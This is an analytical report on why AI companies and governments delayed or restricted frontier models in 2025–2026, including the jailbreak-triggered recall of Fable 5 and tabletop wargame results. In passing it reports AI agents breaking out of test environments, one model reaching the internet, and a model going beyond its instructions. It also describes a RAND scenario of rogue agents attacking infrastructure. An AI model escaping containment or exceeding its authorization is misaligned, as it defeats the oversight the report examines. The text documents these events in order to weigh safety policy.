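After an internal finding about Astra's cyber abilities, OpenAI staged the model's release rather than withholding it. It began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, less than a month after the finding. The version for ordinary users refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI limited full access to a small group of testers. Meanwhile, OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company said it now wanted stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, so the new rules may be stricter. But an outsider could not have relied on the old rules to predict what OpenAI would do with Astra.

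On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it was delaying the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because its own researchers had raised concerns. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" once OpenAI weighed that ability against unauthorized behaviour. OpenAI did not give a new date. OpenAI made the announcement during the September training pause, a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump.

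Anthropic paused its general releases that autumn because its misuse classifiers fell short of what Amodei, in the essay that Johnson quotes, thinks more capable models require. The pauses were not prompted by incidents.

Anthropic's delay in training its next model is harder to classify. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that, according to Amodei, neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the delay. Anthropic had raised the standard it wanted to meet before training and needed time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to this work and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior leaders. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Mynavi News reported that smaller research projects continue during the delay, and Anthropic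 says it will wait beyond January if its progress is unsatisfactory.

### Do incidents and internal tests matter more than requests?

The table sets out these holds by what prompted them.

| Hold | What prompted it | What stopped | Length | What ended it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Safety team's warning | Release | About a week | Further tests |
| OpenAI's open-weight model, July 2025 | Wish for more safety tests | Release | Under four weeks | Tests of deliberate misuse |
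| Mythos, February 2026 | Anthropic's view of its dangers | Release | About four months | Anthropic's decision |
| OpenAI's long-running model, before July 2026 | Unwanted actions in internal use | Internal use | Unknown | New tests and monitoring |
| OpenAI's latest models, August 2026 | Hugging Face break-in and Astra's cyber abilities | Reinforcement learning | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Stronger isolation and monitoring |
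| Anthropic's training environments, August 2026 | Break-ins during tests | Higher-risk training and some cyber tests | Several weeks for training | Unknown |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Internal finding on cyber abilities | General access to its strongest cyber functions | Open-ended | No end announced at launch |
| OpenAI's most capable models, September 2026 | A model reached the internet | Training and internal use | 11 days | Escape tests and repairs |
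| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Researchers' concerns | Release | Open-ended | No date announced |
| Anthropic's new frontier models, autumn 2026 | Weak misuse classifiers | General release | Until the classifiers improve | No date announced |
| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | A higher safety standard | Start of pretraining | At least six weeks | Review due in January |

Real incidents or unwanted behaviour contributed to four of the eleven holds. In five others, the company acted on an internal finding, a staff warning or its own view of a model's dangers. The companies cited neither an incident nor a failed test for the remaining two, OpenAI's open-weight model and Anthropic's next model. No developer gave an outside request as its reason for any of the eleven holds.

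The training delay is the most likely exception, because Anthropic was under heavy criticism when Amodei presented it. The company had already disclosed the delay in its prospectus on 26 October, so earlier criticism might have contributed to it, but two events in November can't have caused it. A coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). A few days later, on 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters and called for a ban on AI systems that build more capable successors. On the ban the protesters wanted, Anthropic offered only its 14-day trial wait, and Amodei proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days.

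This pattern doesn't prove that companies ignore outsiders. Companies choose which reasons to publish, and they may prefer to present a delay as their own idea. Outsiders also supplied some of the facts that companies acted on. Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI disclosed its role in it, and Google revealed what Gemini had done only after a newspaper asked questions.

The requested pauses were also much longer and broader than the holds. The 2023 signatories wanted every laboratory to stop for six months, whereas most of the completed holds in the table involved one company and lasted less than a month. Companies may prefer short, narrow stops to long, general ones, whoever proposes them. A fairer test would be an outside evaluator's request to postpone one launch by a week because of one test result, as in the invented case. As far as is publicly known, none of the eleven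 holds began with such a request.

The table also leaves out times when a test worried someone and the company carried on. OpenAI's admission about early signals suggests that this has happened, but nobody outside the companies knows how often. The cases are therefore fairly strong evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic responded to incidents with real stops in the summer of 2026, but much weaker evidence of how often an internal warning leads to a delay.

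Incidents may be so effective because a break-in largely settles whether the danger is real and shows the company what to repair, which raises both p and d in the formula. The 2023 signatories could offer neither a demonstrated failure nor an agreed list of repairs. An outside tester who wants a delay will probably have more success with a specific fault and a way to check the fix than with a general warning.

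### How companies justify carrying on

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework published in 2023, committed the company to pause whenever its models became too capable for its safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy so that it would pause for lack of adequate safeguards only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. This reasoning resembles the formula's discount for rivals.

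A lead is a poor measure of that discount, because a competitor with an equally capable model may have better safeguards. The condition also fails when two companies are level, because each can say it has no lead and continue. Anthropic has since been somewhat more cautious than the condition requires. Holding back Mythos fits the policy, since Amodei says the company had a lead of several months. By autumn its position was weaker, but it still put off training its next model.

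The blogger thezvi, however, concludes from Anthropic's prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. He also reads the prospectus as a plan to have AI systems improve their successors, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. The protesters wanted to ban the same process. Anthropic's 14-day trial slows it slightly, though the company can still use the new model for safety and security research during the wait.

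Amodei's call in September 2026 to "pace the frontier" was an attempt to change what rival companies do. By pacing, he meant that companies would take enough time to make their models safe and outsiders would confirm that they had, but training wouldn't have to halt. He argued that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build the next generation, and that the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a misaligned group of agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet. He asked for evaluators inside companies, common limits agreed among developers in democratic countries, and coordination with other governments. Anthropic committed to the first step alone.

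Altman agreed and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Musk posted that Amodei was right. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown, and pointed out that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. His answer would in effect leave each company to judge its own products, which is how all eleven holds in the table came about. Nothing has yet clearly tested Altman's agreement. OpenAI paused training eight days after Amodei's essay, but it did so because a model had reached the internet.

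On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a statement saying the company would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it. They asked every frontier developer to make the same commitment. Tech Trenches objects that the statement includes no numerical threshold, timeline or enforcement body. Without these, nobody can tell when the commitment would require OpenAI to stop.

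On the same day, Amodei (2026) made his own case against stopping altogether in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He cites the benefits of AI, the danger of authoritarian states building it first, and his belief that developers can build it safely. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He also argues that a careful company at the frontier improves the others. When a job candidate chooses Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top" and admits that being ahead also speeds up the field.

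In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that Amodei explains neither why he believes Anthropic can build such systems safely nor how he would discover that he was wrong. This is a serious gap, because the promise to stop depends entirely on the company noticing its mistake. He also asks whether Amodei would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined it. If so, rivals are the real obstacle and an agreement could remove it; if not, Amodei would have to defend continuing on the technology's benefits and safety alone. Thezvi accepts that the race to the top spreads good practices, but thinks the best current practices are still far from adequate and that the industry therefore gets too little in return for speeding up.

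### What a delay costs the company

Sceptics doubt that these holds are sacrifices, because a company that delays an unfinished product gives up little and gains a reputation for responsibility. Tech Trenches makes this argument against Anthropic and traces the pattern back to 2019, when Amodei led the OpenAI research team behind GPT-2 and the company called the model too dangerous to release in full. The post points out that Anthropic kept launching products after the first essay, with Claude Opus 5.5 in September and new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November. Anthropic had also told investors about the training delay a month before presenting it to the public as a safety measure, and it alone decides when the delay ends.

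Anthropic's share price rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, which at least shows that investors did not see six weeks as a disaster. Even Tech Trenches hesitates to credit the essay with the increase, because the company joined a set of global stock indexes that day and index funds had to buy its shares.

The companies reply that caution is expensive and slows their work. OpenAI wrote in August that its security work had brought "great cost and delays" to frontier research, and it estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. Anthropic warned investors that training pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. These are the companies' own statements, but Anthropic's warning deserves some weight because it appeared in a prospectus. If the statements were meant to win over critics, they haven't worked very well,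 since several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic in recent months.

The sceptical reading fits some holds much better than others. It is plausible for OpenAI's open-weight model, which was already late and which the team wanted to improve in other ways, but weak for the pauses after the break-ins, when OpenAI interrupted work already under way. GPT-6.1 Astra falls in between. A model that exceeds its instructions endangers others and also puts off customers, so OpenAI had both safety and commercial reasons to hold it back. The decision is welcome either way, but it doesn't show what OpenAI would do with a model that customers loved and that endangered only other people.

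The better evidence on that question comes from Mythos, the restricted functions of GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic's wait for better misuse classifiers. In each case, the company limited access to a capable model mainly because someone might use it to harm third parties, and it could keep selling something else in the meantime. Limiting Mythos probably involved the largest sacrifice, a four-month lead, though Amodei is the only source for that lead.

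## Have governments asked for delays, or agreed to them?

In June 2026, the US government held back the newest models of two companies. It made Anthropic withdraw a model that was already on sale, and two weeks later it persuaded OpenAI to limit the launch of another. Both restrictions ended within three weeks. President Trump has refused a general slowdown in AI development, and no other government is known to have agreed to one.

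### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went only to vetted partners for defensive security work. A source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that Anthropic had told officials about the launch several times and they had not objected.

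Amazon researchers then found a way of wording requests that gets past Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak). Amazon reported it to Anthropic, in which it has invested at least $13 billion. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government learned of it almost by accident. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak during a call with White House officials about another matter. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day, adding that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, not only Anthropic's. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called officials that evening and the next morning.

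Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He would neither confirm nor deny Jassy's role, S&P Global (2026) reported. The calls may have prompted the evaluation, but if so, officials completed it in about a day.

The two sides disagree about what happened on Friday, 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours that morning trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat. According to Reuters, David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that Amodei had "refused" to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A source close to Anthropic denied any refusal. The formal order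 arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had sent an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The department often uses such letters to control chip sales to China, but never before on this scale, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Anthropic now needed a licence before it could give any foreign national access to either model, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

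Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. One covers exports that might serve military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. An export-control expert told Freifeld and Shepardson (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*) that Commerce had never used the second provision before.

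The order's legality is doubtful. American rules treat the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, but people who use Fable 5 receive only answers to their questions and never see the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the department ruled in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it, and had treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The department could reply that a foreign laboratory can partly copy a model by training another one on its answers. Yet the same rules exempt compiled software, which a skilled engineer can also partly reconstruct. Lutnick's order also covered foreigners from every country, although the military-intelligence provision applies only to a list of countries. Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but Lutnick withdrew the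 controls a week later, so the courts may never decide whether the order was lawful.

### Did one jailbreak justify a recall?

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might use the models, but he did not say how. Officials believed the jailbreak unlocked dangerous hacking abilities. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, the jailbreak gave access to all the capabilities of the more advanced Mythos model.

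Anthropic described something much smaller in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company says the technique got Fable 5 to identify some software weaknesses and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same weaknesses. Every model it tried could write the demonstration, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

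If that is right, the recall prevented almost no harm, because an attacker could get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic tested this argument, which developers often don't do, but it ran the comparison itself. Anthropic also showed the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security. She told Axios that the researchers had asked only what ordinary defenders would ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking for the restrictions to be lifted.

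But the comparison covers only the tasks in Amazon's report. Officials could reasonably worry that a trick that worked on an easy task would also work on a hard one. Anthropic itself described the underlying model as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. The dispute is therefore about whether one narrow jailbreak makes a broader one likely. Anthropic thinks it doesn't. It sets its filters to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and it says this jailbreak unlocked only requests within that margin. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had helped it spend thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, and none had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a range of dangerous abilities. This is fairly good evidence that such a jailbreak was hard to find, though not that it didn't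 exist. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) concedes that someone will probably find one eventually.

Anthropic also objected to the standard the order implied. It argued that every developer's safeguards have narrow jailbreaks, so recalling a model over a narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases. This is a strong objection to a general rule. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible at present.

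Officials also complained about how Anthropic had behaved. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access instead of dismissing it as isolated. Sources also told Fox Business that the government had warned Anthropic that this launch would be the first test of a new executive order on AI. Anthropic says nobody gave it the details. If the government's account is right, Lutnick was partly punishing a poor response to a warning, and a brief voluntary pause on Thursday night might have harmed Anthropic much less than the recall did.

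Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes three outside critics with differing views. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's head of AI research, blamed Amodei's "fear mongering" for the episode. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, agreed that Anthropic had invited strict controls but called the order a significant step towards centralized control of computing. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, found the order "baffling" because the administration had been loosening controls on advanced chips for China while it cut off allies who were using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems.

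Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House also demanded an explanation. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), they asked Lutnick what technical tests he had relied on and whether models still on sale had the same abilities. They also asked whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, and what it would have to show to get its models back.

### What brought the models back

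Senior Anthropic engineers had reached Washington by 14 June, but the talks stalled two days later. On 26 June, the government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter with the government's help, and it reported that the filter blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocked harmless coding requests more often than before. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models, examined both the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". A favourable verdict on the old safeguards would be awkward for the Commerce Department, which had ordered the recall, but Anthropic is the only public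 source for that verdict. Lutnick said in a statement, quoted in CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*, that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, but he gave no test results.

Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, to report serious jailbreaks quickly, and to provide computing power for government research. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it has begun drafting a common scale for judging jailbreaks. The scale measures how much more a jailbreak lets a user do than existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker must still do, and how easily others could find it. If the scale had existed on 12 June, Anthropic would have given Amazon's jailbreak a very low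 score on the first measure, and officials would have had to explain why they disagreed.

The settlement does not match very well the reason Lutnick gave in his letter, which was foreign military intelligence. A filter against one technique does little to stop a foreign spy from opening an account, and foreign users regained access on 1 July. The new filter dealt with Amazon's report, and the promises probably did more to restore trust. Christopher Padilla, who helped run export controls under President George W. Bush, welcomed the outcome but said it showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

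### The request to OpenAI

While Anthropic was still negotiating, two White House offices, one for cyber policy and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source said the offices stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Stan's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (2026) reports that Altman told staff officials would approve access "customer by customer" during the preview.

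OpenAI agreed. It began the preview on 26 June and shared the names of the participating partners with the government, but it wrote that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users. Fortune (2026) reported that the company called the preview a "short-term step" and the surest way to a wider release within weeks. CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

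This hold was probably less disruptive than the recall of Fable 5, because no customer had come to depend on GPT-5.6 and OpenAI had been discussing the release with officials since before Anthropic's trouble began. The benefits of the delay are harder to judge. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks but did not describe them (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the government's tests found a fault, or whether OpenAI would have made the same changes anyway.

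It is unclear whether the government gave permission. A source told Axios that OpenAI had received approval. A White House official replied in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. The official cited an executive order that Trump had signed on 2 June. The order set up voluntary testing, which lets developers share a model with the government up to 30 days before release, and ruled out compulsory licensing.

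A month before the order, the administration had discussed making some frontier models wait for government clearance, and one of Trump's economic advisers compared the idea to the approval of new medicines, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. Trump's order rejected compulsory clearance, yet ten days later Lutnick imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic. Kessler told the House committee in July that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary path. OpenAI was free to refuse the request, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic, a competitor that had fallen out with the government.

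### Calls for a general slowdown

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, which soon had more than 1,200 signatures. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to control the pace of automated AI development. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* reported that the signatories included Amodei and two of his co-founders.

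The frontier lab employees who signed the open letter did not ask for a slowdown to begin. Thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* supports the letter and stresses that it is about preparing for coordination later. The signatories wrote that the world does not yet have the tools to deliberately control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole, and they accepted that no laboratory is in a position to slow down alone. The letter therefore asks for less than the 2023 call for a six-month pause and is easier for company leaders to sign. Altman said he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials and that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

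Trump refused to slow AI development as the debate intensified in the autumn. In September, after Amodei's first essay on pacing, Trump said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Later that month he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", and on 29 September he promised never to "stifle" AI. He regards the industry as vital to global competition and as a driver of the American stock market, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

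On the day of that promise, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six chief executives: Altman, Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Their companies agreed to let internal and external auditors assess safety, and the text allows for later regulation. But the Accord is voluntary, so a company that launches a model against its auditor's advice breaks no law. It may still help someone who wants a delay, if auditors see evidence that the developer would otherwise withhold.

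Trump has also opened talks with China. On 25 September, after his summit with President Xi Jinping, the US government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. In its own statement, China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Neither government announced a limit on its own AI development. The incident channel could still help the two countries check on each other, which they would need to do in a joint delay.

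The elections of November 2026 improved the prospects for binding rules. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), members of both parties support bills that would require frontier developers to follow a risk management framework. Other proposals include mandatory kill switches and a ban on superintelligence. At least one new member, William Lawrence of Michigan, campaigned for a pause in AI development.

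But the new Congress does not meet until January, and Trump can veto what it passes. Democrats have not agreed on who should write the bills. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker of the House, has not ruled out a special panel on AI. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own authority. Much of the voters' anger was about data centres, and a law that makes data centres pay for their own electricity could satisfy many of those voters without delaying any dangerous models.

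### Which governments could order a delay?

A government that wants to hold back a model needs a legal power, unless the developer agrees. The table compares the main ones.

| Government | Power | Use so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| European Union | Since August 2026, the European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model | No known use |
| US federal government | Export controls on foreign nationals' access; no general licensing of models | Anthropic, June 2026 |
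| US states | Laws on safety frameworks and incident reports; lawsuits by attorneys general | Lawsuits against OpenAI, but no known order to hold back a model |
| United Kingdom | No specific power over frontier models | Voluntary testing |
| China | Security assessment and registration before many public launches; power to suspend services | Routine, mostly to control content |

The EU has the clearest power. Under its AI Act, the Commission can demand information about a general-purpose model, evaluate it and then request changes or a recall. A developer that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can challenge the fine in court. Anthropic said it wanted governments to be able to block unsafe releases under a fair and transparent law, and the EU's process is much closer to that than Lutnick's letter. It is probably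 also slower, and it mainly concerns models on the European market, so the Commission would find it hard to stop a training run in California.

European authorities have used other laws to stop an AI service. In March 2023, days after a leak of users' data, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. The authority was concerned about privacy and the protection of children. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy for about four weeks and restored it after giving users more information and more control over their data.

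China is the only government in the table that routinely makes developers wait. Companies that offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion must pass a security assessment and register the service, and regulators can suspend a service that breaks the rules. But these checks were designed mostly to keep prohibited content away from the public, so a model could pass them and still be good at breaking into networks. The rules also exempt models that a company develops and uses without offering them to the public, and this kind of internal deployment worries many researchers.

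In the United States, California and New York have passed laws that require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, though New York's doesn't take effect until January 2027. These laws can reveal a problem, but they don't require developers to get permission before launching. In December 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws he considered burdensome, arguing that the country needed a single set of rules to keep pace with China. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, replied that an executive order can't block states. Florida has since gone further than any statute with its court motion against OpenAI, which would restrict training as well as release if it succeeded.

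Britain has one of the most experienced public testing bodies, the AI Security Institute, but no law that lets the government stop a launch. The institute's testers worked on Fable 5 before release, so they may have known more about its safeguards than most governments with stronger powers did, but they would still have needed Anthropic's consent to delay the launch.

### Do governments act only on a specific scare?

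The American cases suggest that officials act when shown a security problem in a particular model, but refuse requests to slow the whole industry. Italy's order fits this pattern, since it followed a specific data leak.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which was far stronger evidence of danger than a jailbreak that produced routine security work. Yet, as far as is publicly known, the federal government did not order OpenAI to hold back any model afterwards. OpenAI had stopped some of the work itself, which made an order less necessary. The export controls used in June were also a poor fit, because they restrict foreigners' access to a technology and the agents had escaped during a test inside the company. OpenAI's better relations with the administration may also have helped.

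The June order had causes besides the jailbreak. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled it a "supply chain risk". Anthropic later angered security officials by adding about 50 organizations to a list of 111 approved users of Mythos, including a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. According to a *Washington Post* report that Herrera and Nolan cite, the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Amazon's report may have given officials an opportunity to do what some of them already wanted to do.

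The administration also treated GPT-5.6 as dangerous, so hostility to Anthropic can't be the whole explanation. An official told Axios in June that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration, and the request to OpenAI followed within two weeks. The administration treated the two companies very differently, but OpenAI was cooperating and its model was not yet on sale. Two cases in one month are too few to separate the effect of a model's abilities from that of a company's standing in Washington.

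American officials most often cite rivalry with China when they refuse general limits. In FedScoop's *White House gives Congress its AI policy wishlist in new legislative framework*, the administration's stated aim is to "win the AI race". This applies the formula's discount for rivals to a whole country. But the administration has applied this reasoning inconsistently. It has allowed more advanced chips to go to China, which probably helps Chinese developers more than delaying one American model by a few weeks would. In June it also took the strongest American models away from American companies and allies. The administration seems to treat rivalry as a strong reason against a long, general slowdown but a much weaker one against a short hold.

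Officials also depend on companies for much of their evidence. Amazon supplied the report that alarmed them, and much of the reason for alarm came from Anthropic, which had warned for months that Mythos was too dangerous for the public. Kessler said that the government makes its own independent assessments, and CAISI did test Fable 5's safeguards. A government office can check one jailbreak in a couple of weeks, but to justify a general slowdown, it would have to judge how fast several companies are advancing in private and whether their safety research can keep up. *Pacing the Frontier*, which employees signed, acknowledges that nobody has good tools for this. As Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told the Associated Press, oversight also gets harder as models become more powerful.

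The administration also has economic reasons to refuse a general slowdown. The recall hurt Anthropic while it was preparing to sell shares at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion, so the administration was willing to impose a large cost on one company. A general slowdown would affect every large AI developer, their suppliers, and a stock market that Trump treats as a measure of his success. He has given both the economy and China as reasons for refusing, and it is not yet clear which matters more to him. It would become clearer if China offered to accept a limit that inspectors could check, because rivalry would then be a much weaker reason to refuse, while a slowdown would still be expensive. Neither government has publicly made such an offer.

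## What do people choose when a tabletop exercise puts the question to them?

A tabletop exercise is a simple form of wargame in which people play decision-makers discussing an invented crisis. A facilitator describes the situation, lets the players argue about what to do, and decides what results from their actions. An organizer can give the same problem to several groups, which isn't possible in a real crisis.

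RAND, an American research institute, has run tabletop exercises on artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios when the institute published its first results in October 2025, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number in the hundreds. The AI Futures Project drew on about 25 exercises when it wrote its scenario *AI 2027*. These figures don't cover how the games ended, so the evidence on whether players slow down comes from accounts of particular exercises.

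| Exercise | Runs | Side the players take | Situation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intelligence Rising | 43 | Several governments and companies | A race to build advanced AI |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | US government | A deadly cyberattack by rogue AI agents |
| Two Moonshots | 6 | US government | China starts a crash programme to build AGI, and a US company claims to have it |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | US government | A virus designed with AI causes a pandemic |
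| RAND Europe's exercises | 3 | German, Dutch or French government | Criminals misuse a model that the state has funded |
| AI Futures Project's exercises | About 25 for *AI 2027*, more since | Governments, AI companies, the safety community and the AI itself | The last months before superhuman AI |

### Forty-three games without a delayed deployment

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop game that a group of academics has been developing since 2019. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes people playing it with cards and dice. Four or more teams, each representing a government or company such as the United States, China, Google or Tencent, compete to build advanced AI. The competition pushes players to move fast, but the designers also want them to learn about catastrophic risks, which should make them more careful.

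Gruetzemacher and Avin (2024) report that three facilitators saw teams trade safety for speed across 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. In almost all the games, the facilitator offered the option to delay deployment, and no team took it.

If there were about 40 such offers and each group decided independently, we can say with 95% confidence that players like these would accept at most about 7% of the time. Real companies seem more cautious, having announced eleven holds since February 2025. One reason may be that most real holds followed an incident or an internal warning. A team in a race game faces its rivals across the table and feels the loss of its lead immediately, while the fault that a delay might uncover remains abstract.

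Teams did try to slow down together. International agreements came up repeatedly, and Gruetzemacher and Avin consider cooperation between countries crucial to avoiding catastrophe in the games. But the agreements often broke down, as you would expect from the payoff table with customers, where each side gains by breaking a promise to wait. The facilitators also found that cybersecurity was critical, since a team that pauses while it is ahead keeps its lead only if nobody steals its model.

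Unexpected crises could dramatically change the course of a game. RAND's exercises begin with a crisis, so they are a better guide to what people do once something has gone wrong.

### Agreeing on a response before agreeing on the cause

Robot Insurgency is a two-hour RAND exercise that requires no preparation. Players take the roles of the cabinet-level officials who advise the US president on national security, and the facilitator chairs their meeting as national security adviser. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs held over two months from spring 2025. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One group consisted entirely of officials, and another had 11 analysts and one official. Because the groups' makeup varied this much, the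 players' backgrounds probably don't explain the results on which all four groups agreed.

In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, intelligence agencies have confirmed that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents, whose motives are unknown, are now spreading through networks worldwide and taking control of factories.

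All four groups argued about who was behind the attack, because the possible answers called for incompatible responses. If it was China, players considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was rogue AI agents, they thought the United States would need China's help within days to lock down networks.

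While the cause was uncertain, the players looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible. They proposed strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to neutralize dangerous robots and vehicles. Uncertainty about further attacks made them more willing to take preventive action, even if it was disruptive.

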